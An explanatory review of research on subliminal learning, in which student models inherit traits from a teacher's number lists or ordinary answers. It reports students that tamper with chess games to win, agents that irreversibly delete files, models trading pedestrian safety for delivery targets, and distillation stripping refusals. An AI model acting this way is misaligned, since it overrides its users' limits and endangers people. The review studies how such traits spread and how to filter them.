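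Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derive the same guarantee for the digit experiment and then extend the analysis beyond a single training step. Once the weights drift and examples interfere with one another, the guarantee fails, but part of the pull remains. They also explain why noise teaches the student more than real pictures do. Pictures of one kind affect the network in only a few directions, while noise affects it in all of them, much as the second input did in the two-weight example.

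Language models seem to show the same slow build-up. Liu and colleagues scored each number sequence by how much more probable the teacher's special prompt made it. The score correlated only weakly, at 0.05 to 0.27, with the effect of a single training step on that sequence. But when they sorted the sequences into ten groups by score and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the score correlated at 0.77 to 0.85 with how far the student moved towards the trait.

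### Where the trait sits in the text

Suppose a list of numbers so far reads 654, 823, 571. A teacher that loves owls might continue with 298, and one that loves cats with 312. At most other points the two would write the same thing, so a student can't learn from those points which teacher it has. A position where two teachers with different traits would choose different next words (here, numbers) is a divergence token.

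Finding divergence tokens is straightforward for anyone who has both teachers. Tang and Yen ran their two teachers, one harm-accepting and one harm-avoiding, over each teacher's answers and recorded the token each predicted as most likely at every position. They marked a position if the teacher that wrote the answer predicted the actual token and the other predicted a different one. This picked out about 2% of positions. The words there were ordinary, so a filter that deleted suspicious words would not catch them. For example, "How" was a divergence token in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and in none of its appearances in the harm-avoiding teacher's.

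Schrodi and colleagues, who introduced the idea, tested it on number sequences by leaving the divergence tokens out of the student's loss, so the student still read them but no longer learned to predict them. Most of the transfer disappeared, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026). With Tang and Yen's longer, ordinary answers, however, the same treatment removed 28% of the difference between students of the two teachers for one student model and 64% for another, compared with leaving out as many random tokens. Perhaps small differences in probability at other positions add up, even where both teachers would choose the same word.

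Schrodi and colleagues' work also counts against an earlier explanation by Zur and colleagues. Zur's group found that raising a model's probability of writing "owl" also raised its probability of writing certain numbers, such as 087, and that prompting a model with 087 could make it favour owls. They proposed that a teacher that favours owls writes these entangled numbers more often, and that training on them makes the student favour owls too. But when Schrodi and colleagues left the entangled numbers out of training, the student still picked up the preference.

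Divergence tokens show where the student gets its information, but they don't explain why learning to write 298 instead of 312 should make it prefer owls.

### What changes inside the student

As a language model processes text, each of its layers passes on a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Adding one fixed list, called a steering vector, to the activations can make a model more cheerful or more inclined to talk like a pirate. To explain how the trait is passed on, Blank and colleagues argue that a system prompt about cats works much like a steering vector, and that the student learns to add a similar vector to its own activations.

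The teacher's vector was the average difference between the model's activations with and without the cat prompt. The student's vector was the average difference between its activations before and after training. The two vectors pointed in similar directions and became more similar as training went on.

To test whether the teacher's vector was necessary, they kept the cat prompt but removed the vector from the activations while the teacher wrote its numbers. Students trained on these numbers showed almost no preference for cats. To test whether the vector was sufficient, they dropped the prompt and added only the vector. Students trained on those numbers came to prefer cats, and in several set-ups named them about 20 times as often as the original model did. Similar tests of the student's vector gave less clear results. Adding it to an untrained model produced much of the preference, and undoing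 the student's change along that direction removed more than half of the preference but not all of it, so something else in the student also contributes.

The account predicts that a trait will transfer only if a steering vector can produce it. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals and found that, in Qwen, the success of steering and the success of transfer had a correlation of 0.75. Steering couldn't make the model prefer raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students didn't learn to prefer them from numbers either. Steering did produce a preference for peacocks, but training produced one only when the researchers made ten passes over the data instead of two.

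It may also explain why the teacher and student must be copies of the same model. A cat vector affects conversations about pets as one would expect, but it also happens to affect unrelated text, for example by making 298 more likely than 312. Filtering removes the mentions of cats but leaves these side effects. A student that is a copy of the same model can reproduce them most easily by adopting the vector. In a different model, that vector doesn't exist or has different side effects.

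Hadley and Gultepe found evidence that the link between the numbers and cats is accidental. They added random noise to the weights of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, then used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. Noise should have weakened it if the numbers reflected meaningful associations with cats.

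But Hadley and Gultepe disagree with Blank's group about the vector. They compared students of teachers given a steering vector with students of teachers given a system prompt. The first group had clearly learned the teacher's vector. The second showed no sign of one, although they liked the teacher's favorite animals at least as much. The disagreement may arise because the two research groups measured different things. Blank and colleagues measured activations in the prompt, while Hadley and Gultepe averaged over the tokens of the reply and compared the result with a vector they had made by asking the model about animals. However, Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train a steering vector directly on the prompted teachers' numbers, which is unexpected on Blank's account.

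A single vector also seems too simple to explain some of the traits that can pass between models. Dubiński and colleagues, three of whom worked on Cloud's original paper, trained a teacher to predict the four outputs of a small random neural network from its four inputs. A student trained on the teacher's word lists and everyday answers, with all digits removed, learned part of this skill. Its predictions explained 38% of the variation in the outputs, against 92% for the teacher. The best steering vector the researchers could find matched the student on inputs within the usual range, but outside that range it explained only 11% of the variation, against 29% for the student.

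This student had the advantage of learning from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens. When trained on the text alone, it learned to answer with four numbers but not which four. But text alone was enough to improve a skill the model already partly had. A student trained on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated requests improved its accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%.

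Dubiński and colleagues also used a teacher steered to cheat at chess by tampering with the game, for example overwriting the position on the board. Students that learned from its number lists tried to hack the game in 58.3% of matches, compared with 10.9% for the original model. These students, too, had the teacher's probabilities to learn from. This result is much closer to what safety researchers fear than a favourite animal is, because the students carried the behaviour into a task where they could act on it.

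A student may also pick up a teacher's topic without the teacher's attitude towards it. Most experiments use teachers that love something, so they can't distinguish a student that has learned to love cats from one that has only become more likely to mention them. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers from a teacher that hated cats. Asked which animal they loved, these students named the cat 39% of the time, almost as often as students of a cat-loving teacher (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). Attitude did matter for the colour crimson. Students of a teacher that loved it named it as their favourite in 65% of answers, against 3% for students of one that hated it. If the topic passes more reliably than the attitude, a developer can't assume that a student will share its teacher's opinion of a topic it now mentions often.

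### The dispute over LoRA

Nearly all the experiments on open models used LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices whose product is added to them. For a 4,000 by 4,000 block of weights, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers. LoRA of rank 8 trains 64,000, in one matrix of 4,000 by 8 and another of 8 by 4,000. A higher rank lets the model change in more ways.

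Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that the effect is a by-product of this shortcut. As they raised the rank, transfer rose and then fell. A preference for cats was strongest at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, and neither transferred under full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer under full fine-tuning in three models. If this held generally, a lab could protect itself by training all of its model's weights.

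Blank and colleagues found that subliminal learning also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. Plain stochastic gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, while Adam, the usual choice for language models, adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Subliminal learning worked with Adam and failed with plain gradient descent, even when both fitted the numbers equally well. The researchers traced the failure to a small share of weights whose very large gradients overwhelmed the weak signal about cats. Nief's group did get transfer with plain gradient descent, but Blank's group couldn't replicate it.

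These findings are in tension with Cloud and colleagues' theorem, which assumes a plain gradient step and doesn't cover LoRA, but they don't contradict it. The theorem shows only that the student can't move away from the teacher, and the student may move toward the teacher too little to notice.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) have since shown in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that both conditions depend on the amount of data. Nief's group had found that transfer rose and then fell as rank increased, but they had used the same learning rate, or step size, at every rank, and low ranks need larger steps. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the rise disappeared, and transfer was strongest at the lowest rank and fell steadily as rank increased. With 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat 87%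 of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time.

They then gave the students 500,000 different sequences, and the preference passed strongly at every rank tested and under full fine-tuning. Repeating a small set didn't have the same effect. High-rank students that went over 10,000 sequences 40 times had a weaker preference for cats than students that saw 25,800 sequences twice. The preference also passed under plain gradient descent with 100,000 different sequences, but not with 10,000 repeated for the same number of steps.

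Feng and colleagues argue that a student with a lot of freedom and few examples can memorise them one by one. If it has less freedom, or more examples than it can easily memorise, the simplest way to fit them all is to adopt the preference that led the teacher to write them. They tested this by penalising large changes to the weights. At 10,000 sequences, a rank-256 student barely picked up the trait without the penalty, but with it the student picked up the trait about as strongly as a rank-8 student did. Developers often use such penalties as a precaution against a model changing too much, but here the penalty made the trait more likely to pass to the student.

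The claim that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA is therefore wrong in general, though it describes small experiments fairly well. This matters for large labs, where 500,000 examples isn't an unusual amount. DeepSeek used 800,000 to distil R1, although those were long answers on many subjects, not number lists, so the thresholds may be quite different. Feng and colleagues also reported each set-up at the learning rate that brought out the trait most strongly, so their figures show how much can pass, and a developer who tuned for good answers might see less.

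Nief also found that the effect depended heavily on whether the student had the same system prompt in training and in testing. Qwen's default prompt begins by identifying the model as Qwen. One student trained with that prompt named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 12.9% when tested with no system prompt. The researchers could also turn on LoRA's changes for individual tokens, and turning them on only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect for cats and eagles. Feng and colleagues kept the default prompt throughout, so their results don't bear on this finding. A company that trains a model with one system prompt and sells it with another might lose much of an inherited trait. It might also miss the trait in testing and have a customer bring it back by using a different prompt.

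### Which models and traits fail

Van der Weijden and colleagues' September 2026 reproduction is the broadest check on how general the effect is. They couldn't repeat the original experiments on GPT-4.1 because OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning for it, so they used three small open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Google's Gemma 3 4B and Mistral's Ministral 8B. They tried actors and politicians as well as ten animals, and in some runs the teacher continued chess openings instead of number lists.

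The central result held up, though it was stronger in Qwen than in Gemma. Number lists passed on preferences better than chess moves did, and preferences for politicians passed more strongly than preferences for animals. After training on numbers from a teacher with a strong preference for Donald Trump, the Qwen student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. Lists of single digits passed on animal preferences better than lists of three-digit numbers, although the researchers had expected shorter numbers to carry less because there are fewer of them to choose from.

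Ministral showed almost no effect for any trait or task. In Qwen, the effect was reversed for the elephant, the dog and the tiger, which students named less often than the control did. Such a reversal can happen in principle, as it did in the two-weight model when the trait lay along (1, −1), but invalid answers may be a simpler explanation. Only about half of the answers from Qwen's animal students were valid, compared with 99% before training, and many of the rest didn't name an animal. Feng and colleagues found that their students often answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, yet still brought up the right animal when asked for a story or other everyday text, which a test that counts only one-word answers would miss.

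Whether a particular model picks up a trait also tends to vary between research groups. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, while Hadley and Gultepe's Llama 3.1 students named the teacher's animal almost every time. Even Ministral can be influenced by a teacher, since it shifted towards Tang and Yen's Qwen teachers after training on their ordinary answers.

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) reason that if a system prompt shaped a list of numbers, no other prompt should make those numbers as probable. They therefore search for the prompt that makes the numbers most probable. Their method first finds a string of artificial tokens that does this, then asks the model to put the string into words. On number lists from teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 of 20 searches produced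 a prompt that named the right animal.

The method also recovered the trait from some datasets that had not passed it to the student, so the numbers contained information that the usual training had not transferred. When Hu and colleagues changed the training, for instance by adjusting only the table that turns tokens into the model's internal values, models that had seemed immune began to acquire the trait. A company that trains one student on a set of answers and finds nothing wrong with that student therefore can't conclude that the answers are safe for training another.

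## Whether traits cross between different companies' models

Competing companies' models start from different weights, and in Cloud and colleagues' experiments subliminal learning largely vanished between such models. A company training on a rival's answers could still pick up the rival model's traits if other kinds of text carry them. The best evidence that they do comes from Tang and Yen's imprinting study of October 2026, in which models from three developers learned from ordinary worked answers to science questions.

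### Two teachers that differ in one respect

Tang and Yen wanted teacher models that differed in how they weigh human safety against getting a job done, and in little else. They had Claude write 22 unfinished first-person sentences, each with two endings. For "When a change carries a two percent chance of injury, I", the cautious ending is to hold the change until the risk is gone, and the other is to go ahead because two percent is low enough. Starting from Qwen3-32B, they trained a harm-avoiding teacher to prefer the cautious endings and a harm-accepting teacher to prefer the others. They made a second pair from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, from the French company Mistral.

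The method, latent adversarial training, starts each step by searching for the small change to the model's activations, in a layer three-quarters of the way through, that would push it hardest towards the wrong ending. The model is then trained to give the right ending with that change applied. Ordinary fine-tuning on only 22 sentences might have taught it little more than the sentences themselves.

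Tang and Yen also trained control teachers on 22 sentences about trivial habits, such as giving distances in metres or in feet. They needed these controls because, in a pilot, most of an apparent change in values had come from the training format. A teacher that learned to agree or disagree with statements from personality research became more willing to accept harm, but a control that learned the same format with unrelated statements showed 59% to 68% of the same shift. In the final version, the control teachers were about as careful as the untouched models.

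### What ManagerBench measures

Tang and Yen measured the disposition with a test from *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025). The test puts a model in charge of an operation such as a farm or a bank and gives it a goal and a measure of success. The model must then choose between an option that meets the goal but hurts people and one that protects them but falls short of the goal. The scenarios add pressures a manager might feel: the harm is rare and hard to trace, competitors already accept it, and the company may shut the model down if the model misses its targets.

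The harm-avoidance score is the percentage of these scenarios in which the model picks the harmless option. Failing to choose lowers the score. A second set of scenarios puts only cheap, replaceable objects at risk, such as furniture, so the sensible choice is to pursue the goal. These scenarios identify models that score well by avoiding anything that sounds bad. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, avoided harm to people in 96% of scenarios but accepted damage to objects in only 13%. GPT-4o's figures were 44% and 97%.

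Simhi and colleagues asked 25 people to rate examples. The raters found the situations realistic and judged the options meant to be harmful as more harmful than the alternatives. When asked directly which option was more harmful, the models largely agreed with people, so a low score reflects a model's priorities rather than a failure to notice the harm.

The unmodified Qwen3-32B avoided harm in 51% of scenarios, the harm-accepting version in 25% and the harm-avoiding version in 56%. For Mistral-Small, the figures were 37%, 21% and 48%.

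### Six pairs of teacher and student

Tang and Yen began with 16,364 science and technology questions from two public collections. Each teacher reasoned step by step and gave a final answer. A program checked multiple-choice answers against the official ones, and Google's Gemma 4 judged whether answers to open questions matched the reference answers. In the Qwen3 experiments, Tang and Yen kept only the 6,943 questions that the untouched model, the two opposed teachers and the control had all answered correctly.

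The students were Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral's Ministral-8B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. They generally got better at the task. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, rose from 37% to 55–58% on science questions it hadn't seen, depending on which Qwen3 teacher it had. The table shows the students' harm avoidance after training. The gap is the difference, in percentage points, between students of the two opposed teachers.

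| Teachers made from | Student | Different developers? | After harm-avoiding teacher | After harm-accepting teacher | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-7B | No | 59% | 31% | 27.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Granite-4.1-8B | Yes | 52% | 28% | 23.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | Ministral-8B | Yes | 34% | 19% | 15.2 |
| Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 44% | 31% | 13.6 |
| Mistral-Small | Ministral-8B | No | 16% | 10% | 6.0 |
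| Mistral-Small | Granite-4.1-8B | Yes | 31% | 30% | 0.3 |

Only four of the six pairs have a teacher and student from different developers. The disposition clearly passed to the student in three of those four, and the gap for Granite is nearly as large as the one for Qwen2.5-7B. The largest gap is in a same-developer pair, but sharing a developer doesn't predict much, since Mistral's teachers had less effect on Mistral's own student than on Alibaba's.

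The choice of teacher mattered more. Every student picked up more from the Qwen3 teachers than from the Mistral ones. The two Qwen3 teachers were 31 points apart on ManagerBench and the two Mistral teachers 27, so the smaller gap between the Mistral teachers can't explain much of the difference. Tang and Yen didn't isolate the cause.

The two largest gaps were also smaller when Tang and Yen trained those students twice more with different random seeds. The new gaps were 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B, and 18.6 and 16.7 for Granite, which makes the averages over three runs about 23 and 20 points. Changing the seed sometimes moved a single student's score by 4 to 9 points. They didn't repeat the Mistral experiments, so the 6-point gap for Ministral may be partly due to chance.

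The harm-accepting teacher didn't always make a student worse than it was before. Granite avoided harm in 24% of scenarios before training, 28% after learning from that teacher, and 45% after learning from the unmodified Qwen3. The harm-accepting teacher therefore prevented most of the improvement Granite would otherwise have made. A company that compared its model only before and after distillation would have seen a small gain and had no reason to worry.

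The students that were more careful about harming people were also more careful about damaging objects. Granite accepted damage to objects in 82% of the control scenarios after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and in 93% after learning from the harm-accepting one. The students seem to have learned how heavily to weigh caution against results in general, rather than how to better recognize when people are at risk.

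In one scenario, a delivery fleet can adopt routes that halve delivery times but carry a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. The two Granite students listed much the same benefits and risks. The student of the harm-accepting teacher wrote that leading companies already take such risks, and it chose the faster routes. The other student wrote that the system has a duty to minimise harm, and it kept the safe speeds.

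The shift looks smaller in a test that is less like the teachers' training. PropensityBench blocks an agent's legitimate way of doing a task, increases the pressure, and records whether the agent turns to a forbidden tool. Granite turned to one in 75% of scenarios after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and in 68% after learning from the harm-avoiding one. These figures count unfinished scenarios as safe. If they counted as failures, the two students would score about the same under five of the six kinds of pressure. Two refusal benchmarks showed no consistent difference between students of the opposed teachers.

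### What narrowed the gap

Tang and Yen next tried to remove the inherited disposition by leaving the divergence tokens out of the students' loss. This cut the gap from 27.7 points to 19.6 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite, without significantly changing the students' accuracy on new questions.

Some of these positions may carry verbal habits that the teachers picked up in training. "Spread" and "round" were often divergence tokens in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and never in the harm-avoiding teacher's, while "hold" and "alone" showed the opposite pattern. All four words occur in the endings that Tang and Yen used to train the teachers. One harm-accepting ending treats harm as lighter if it is spread out, and another rounds a risk down. Harm-avoiding endings hold a change, or judge a practice on its effects alone. If the teachers repeated these habits in their science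 answers, any student that reads English could pick them up. This is only a hint, because 941 words had significantly different divergence rates in the two sets of answers.

Leaving out divergence tokens is little help to a company that has only a rival's text, because finding them requires access to both teachers, but the company can still paraphrase the text. Tang and Yen had each of the three student models paraphrase the answers before any distillation, then trained all three students on each set of paraphrases. The gap remained in all nine combinations, but its size varied. When Granite was the student, the gap was 22.2 points with Qwen2.5-7B's paraphrases, 14.7 with Ministral's and 7.3 with Granite's own.

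The paraphrases may have stayed too close to the originals. Over 90% of the words at divergence positions still appeared somewhere in Qwen2.5-7B's versions. Nearly two-thirds were still divergence tokens there, compared with 6% to 12% of words picked at random from positions where the teachers had agreed.

The rewriters also had effects of their own. Answers from the untouched Qwen3 raised Qwen2.5-7B's harm avoidance by 10 points. The same answers lowered it by 14.5 points after Ministral rewrote them, and raised it by 18.6 after Granite did. The rewriters' own dispositions don't explain this, because both Ministral and Granite avoided harm less often than Qwen2.5-7B did. A company that paraphrases a rival's answers to clean them is in effect adding a second teacher, whose influence it can't easily predict.

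Tang and Yen then gave the students safety training on 5,000 pairs of better and worse replies from a public collection. This reduced the difference between students of the harm-accepting teacher and students of the untouched Qwen3 from 16.6 points to 7.0 for Granite, but only from 14.6 to 12.8 for Qwen2.5-7B. After the training, the harm-accepting teacher's Granite student avoided harm in 66% of scenarios, far more than Granite had before the experiment. Safety training can therefore make a student much more careful even if some of the teacher's influence remains.

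The kind of safety training matters. Fine-tuning the students on the safe replies alone, without the worse ones for comparison, lowered harm avoidance to below 8% for all four. Preference pairs that closely resembled ManagerBench's dilemmas raised harm avoidance, but did no better than the general pairs at closing the gap.

Mixing teachers worked quite well. With half of the harm-accepting teacher's answers replaced by the untouched model's, Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 47% of scenarios, about the same as a student trained on the untouched model's answers alone. Granite needed three-quarters of the answers to come from the untouched model. A company could do something similar by using several rivals' models, but this assumes that the others don't share the trait, and it also dilutes traits the company wants.

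### Agents that delete files

Tang and Yen cite an earlier study of agents as evidence that behaviour can cross between model families. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama model to prefer destructive actions, such as deleting a file or closing an account. This teacher wrote plans for harmless jobs such as listing directories and generating reports, and the researchers removed every plan that mentioned deletion or named a destructive tool. They trained student models on the remaining plans and gave them 100 ambiguous jobs, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where they could delete something or take a milder step such as archiving it.

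The effect was large when the student was a copy of the same Llama model. Its first real action was destructive in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. In a version where the actions took effect, the student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of runs, compared with 6.4% for the original. Learning to write short, decisive plans might explain some of this, but a control student, whose teacher had learned the same format with reversible actions, destroyed something in only 11.2% of runs.

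Only one pair used models from different developers, with Meta's Llama as the teacher and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B as the student, and the evidence there is much weaker. The Qwen student chose a destructive action first in 25.5% of trials on average, up from 16.2% for the original Qwen model. The rates in the three training runs were 35.4%, 3.6% and 37.4%, so one student became less destructive than the original.

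Dang and colleagues also had no matched control for this pair. In the Llama experiments, students of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks became 15.2 points more likely to act destructively, more than the 9.3-point rise in Qwen. These Llama students had apparently learned to act immediately, and nearly all of their rise disappeared when they could investigate first. The researchers didn't run a test that let Qwen investigate first, so the same habit could explain its whole rise.

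A smaller experiment suggests more strongly that traits can cross between companies' models. A Llama teacher learned to use chmod, a command that changes a file's permissions, first when other commands would also work. A Qwen student of this teacher used chmod first in 45% of cases, while the original Qwen never did. A Llama student of a randomly trained teacher showed no change. But the test had only 20 tasks, and the researchers say it indicates an effect but doesn't establish its size.

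Filtering was another problem because it removed between 39% and 84% of the destructive teacher's plans and hardly any of the control teachers'. The selection of surviving jobs could therefore have passed information about the teacher to the student, even if every surviving plan was harmless. Tang and Yen's imprinting study avoided this problem because the opposed teachers' students saw the same questions, so the difference between them must have come from the answers.

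### Why number lists mostly fail

When researchers train one developer's model on number lists from another's, they usually find that traits transfer little or not at all. Blank and colleagues tested whether preferences for cats, dogs and tigers pass between Qwen and OLMo, and none did in either direction. After training on lists from a Qwen model that preferred cats, OLMo named the cat in 1.7% of its answers, compared with 1.5% before.

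A faint effect appears with much more data. Feng and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen students on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Llama student named the cat in none of 1,000 answers before training and in a few percent afterward. The Qwen student named it in 57% to 80% of answers after training, depending on the LoRA settings.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), by a different group from the imprinting study, found the same pattern in small models that had only been pretrained. It measured the probability that each student gave to the teacher's favourite animal, which can reveal shifts too small to change many answers. The student's probability was higher than that of every control student in 97% of runs when teacher and student were the same Pythia model, and in 14% when one was a Pythia model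 and the other an OLMo. In the runs where it was higher, the median rise was 35.3 points for the same model and 2.5 points across the two families.

The 14% amounts to 774 runs, and chance would seldom produce more than 229. A shared starting point therefore makes transfer through numbers far stronger, but transfer can happen without one. Some of the strongest cross-model results for Pythia came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability, so they may not reflect what a company would see.

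Tang and colleagues also found that a model's ability to teach is separate from its ability to learn. They took copies of Pythia saved at different points in pretraining and paired each with the others. Some copies passed on a preference well but were slow to acquire one, and others did the reverse. Swapping the roles of two models could change the result a lot. Something similar might explain why the Mistral teachers had so little effect on students that learned readily from Qwen3, though nobody has tested this on models of that size.

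Tang and Yen most likely saw so much more because their data was richer. A typical number experiment asks for up to ten more numbers of at most three digits. In the imprinting study, a worked answer averaged about 540 tokens, and the harm-accepting teacher produced 3.7 million tokens in all. The text was also in English. If the steering-vector account is right, and a love of cats changes a model's numbers only through a side effect of its particular weights, nothing would lead another company's model to connect those numbers with cats. But words such as "risk" or "hold" have similar associations in every model that has learned from human writing.

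Other work on ordinary text supports this. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) reported in *Phantom Transfer* that sentiments passed between unrelated model families through ordinary instruction data, even after filtering. Feng and colleagues think faint traces of meaning that the filters missed explain at least part of this result. When they filtered one such dataset with a different judge, the effect fell by about half in a single run. If they are right, transfer between different companies' models may not be strictly subliminal, because the text would contain evidence of the trait, though too little in any one answer for a reader or a filter to catch reliably.

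Ordinary text doesn't transmit every trait, however. Dubiński and colleagues tried to pass on skill at counting letters through answers to unrelated instructions. The method had worked between copies of one Qwen model, but Nvidia's Nemotron scored 9.5% after training, against 9.3% for its control. Nemotron could learn the skill, since direct training on letter counting raised its score to 80.9%. Perhaps a disposition crosses more easily than a skill because any chatbot can already choose either the safe option or the profitable one, and training only has to change which it prefers. Counting letters requires a procedure that the student may not have.

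The strength of the trait doesn't seem to be the explanation. A system prompt can give a teacher a very strong preference for cats, yet even that barely passes to students through numbers. Tang and Yen's teachers were only 31 points apart, but their Granite students ended up 23.5 points apart.

Part of the difference comes from how the traits are measured. ManagerBench offers two options, and many models are split fairly evenly between them, so a modest influence changes many answers. A model asked for its favourite animal has dozens of possible answers, and an influence of the same size hardly changes how often it names any one of them. The two results can be compared using odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gap between 31.0% and 58.7% harm avoidance corresponds to odds of 0.45 and 1.42, a factor of about 3.2. If the odds of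 OLMo naming the cat had risen by the same factor, the rate would have gone from 1.5% to only 4.6%.

This effect would look small, but Blank and colleagues would have detected it, because they collected 5,000 answers for each test and the margin of error around their 1.7% figure extended only to 2.1%. The comparison slightly understates the number lists' relative effect, because Tang and Yen's gap combines the effects of two opposed teachers, while the cat experiment has only one. Even so, the choice of measure probably can't explain the whole difference, and number lists do seem to transfer traits less strongly between model families.

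### Traits that nobody put there

The main limit of the imprinting study is that Tang and Yen gave the teachers their traits on purpose, because they needed two teachers that were otherwise alike and no company publishes such a pair. Adversarial training may have embedded the disposition unusually deeply, so that it shows even in answers about physics. A value that a commercial model acquired through ordinary training might leave fewer traces in its science answers.

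Tang and Yen's results with ordinary teachers offer some evidence on whether traits cross between companies' models. They trained each student on answers from the ordinary Qwen3-32B and, separately, from the ordinary Mistral-Small. The Qwen3 teacher avoided harm in 51% of scenarios and the Mistral teacher in 37%. All three students also avoided harm more often after learning from Qwen3 than after learning from Mistral: 46% versus 27% for Qwen2.5-7B, 25% versus 11% for Ministral, and 45% versus 31% for Granite.

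So students trained on two models, each used as its developer released it, ended up 14 to 19 points apart on a question of values. That is about as large as some of the gaps Tang and Yen produced deliberately. But the comparison isn't controlled. The teachers also differ in style, length of reasoning and perhaps which questions they could answer, and any of these might change how a student reasons through a dilemma. The rewriting experiment is also a reason for caution, because Granite's paraphrases made students more careful than Granite itself was.

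*Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) describes a more direct way to study this, which is to train other models on the output of a released model already known to have a particular trait, such as the high rate of negative emotion in Google's Gemma 3 27B. This is closer to what happens when a company learns from a rival. But there is no copy of Gemma without the trait to compare against, so it is harder to tell whether a student model inherited the trait itself or changed because of something else in Gemma's answers.

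How a company trains its student may also matter. Tang and Yen used LoRA to train all of their students, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters. In Feng and colleagues' experiments with ordinary answers, full fine-tuning passed on less of the trait than LoRA did at any rank. So if a large lab adjusts all of its model's weights, the model might pick up less of a trait from the same text than these small students did.

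## Whether refusals and safeguards are inherited

Tang and Yen's students became more or less careful about harm depending on their teacher, but their refusals showed no such pattern on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two collections of harmful requests. This is weak evidence about whether refusals transfer, because the teachers hardly differed in how often they refused. The unmodified Qwen3-32B complied with 4.5% of HarmBench's requests, the harm-accepting version with 5.5% and the harm-avoiding version with 5.0%.

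Other researchers have tested refusals more directly, and their results seem to conflict. Anthropic says that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards", and some experiments suggest the same. In other experiments, distilled models refuse harmless requests far more often than ordinary models do.

### What a rival's text contains

Anthropic is right that a model trained on another model's replies does not inherit the safeguards outside the original model. These include account checks and classifiers, separate programs that label text as safe or unsafe and can block a question or a reply. Only the original model's own refusals appear in its replies, so a lab that wants the other safeguards has to build its own.

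A student model can learn to refuse the same way it learns anything else, but only if the lab sends the teacher requests that it refuses. A lab that wants programming skill will send programming questions, nearly all of which the teacher answers, and will probably delete the few refusals because they contain no code. The remaining data then has no examples of how the teacher responds to a request for malware.

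How the student handles such a request depends largely on what kind of model it was before this training. A model that has only been pretrained rarely refuses anything. A chat model already refuses some requests because its developer trained it to, and training it on thousands of examples in which every request gets an answer can erode that habit.

### Losing refusals in training

Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, copied the medical model Meditron-7B using only its text replies, the same access a rival's customer would have. They sent it 48,000 harmless questions from public medical collections and used LoRA to fine-tune Meta's Llama 3 8B on 25,000 of the replies, at a cost of about $12.

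They then gave the models 50 harmful prompts, such as a request for a forged prescription, and had a classifier label each answer. The student answered 43 unsafely, more than either its teacher (33) or the untuned Llama model it was built from (23). On 5,000 harmful prompts that another model had written, the rates of unsafe answers were 65% for the student, 49% for the teacher and 48% for the untuned model.

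Lost refusals explain only part of this. The untuned model refused 11 of the 50 prompts, and the student refused 3. So at least nine of the student's newly unsafe answers were to prompts that the untuned model had also answered, but in a way the classifier considered harmless. Perhaps training on exam answers taught the student to give more direct and usable replies to all requests, including harmful ones.

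The counts are also rough. By one measure Meditron refused 43 of the 50 prompts, yet the classifier marked 33 of its replies as unsafe, so at least 26 replies counted as both refusals and unsafe. One reply, that faking a heart attack is possible but unethical, could reasonably be classed as either. It is also unclear how much the student learned from Meditron in particular. Its answers to harmless questions were less similar to Meditron's than the untuned model's were by one measure, but slightly more similar by another.

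Jahan and Sun didn't train a student on medical answers from another source, such as doctors, so their experiment can't show whether distillation caused the damage or whether any fine-tuning on harmless medical questions would have done the same.

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) compared small chat models trained with and without a larger model's outputs. They trained Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on a public collection of harmless instructions with reference answers. Some models learned only from the reference answers. For others, half of the loss came from the reference answers and half from matching a larger model's probabilities.

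Before training, the Gemma model complied with 16% of SORRY-Bench's requests. It complied with 53% after plain fine-tuning and 51% after distillation. Qwen's rate on HarmBench rose from 18% to 32% with plain fine-tuning and to 31% with distillation. In these cases the teacher made almost no difference. Llama's HarmBench rate, however, rose from 12% to 23% with plain fine-tuning and to 40% with distillation.

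The layout of the training text mattered a lot. Text given to chat models normally has special markers around each speaker's turn. When Budathoki's group left these markers out during distillation but restored them for testing, the Gemma student complied with 19% of SORRY-Bench's requests instead of 51%, and Qwen's HarmBench rate stayed at its original 18%.

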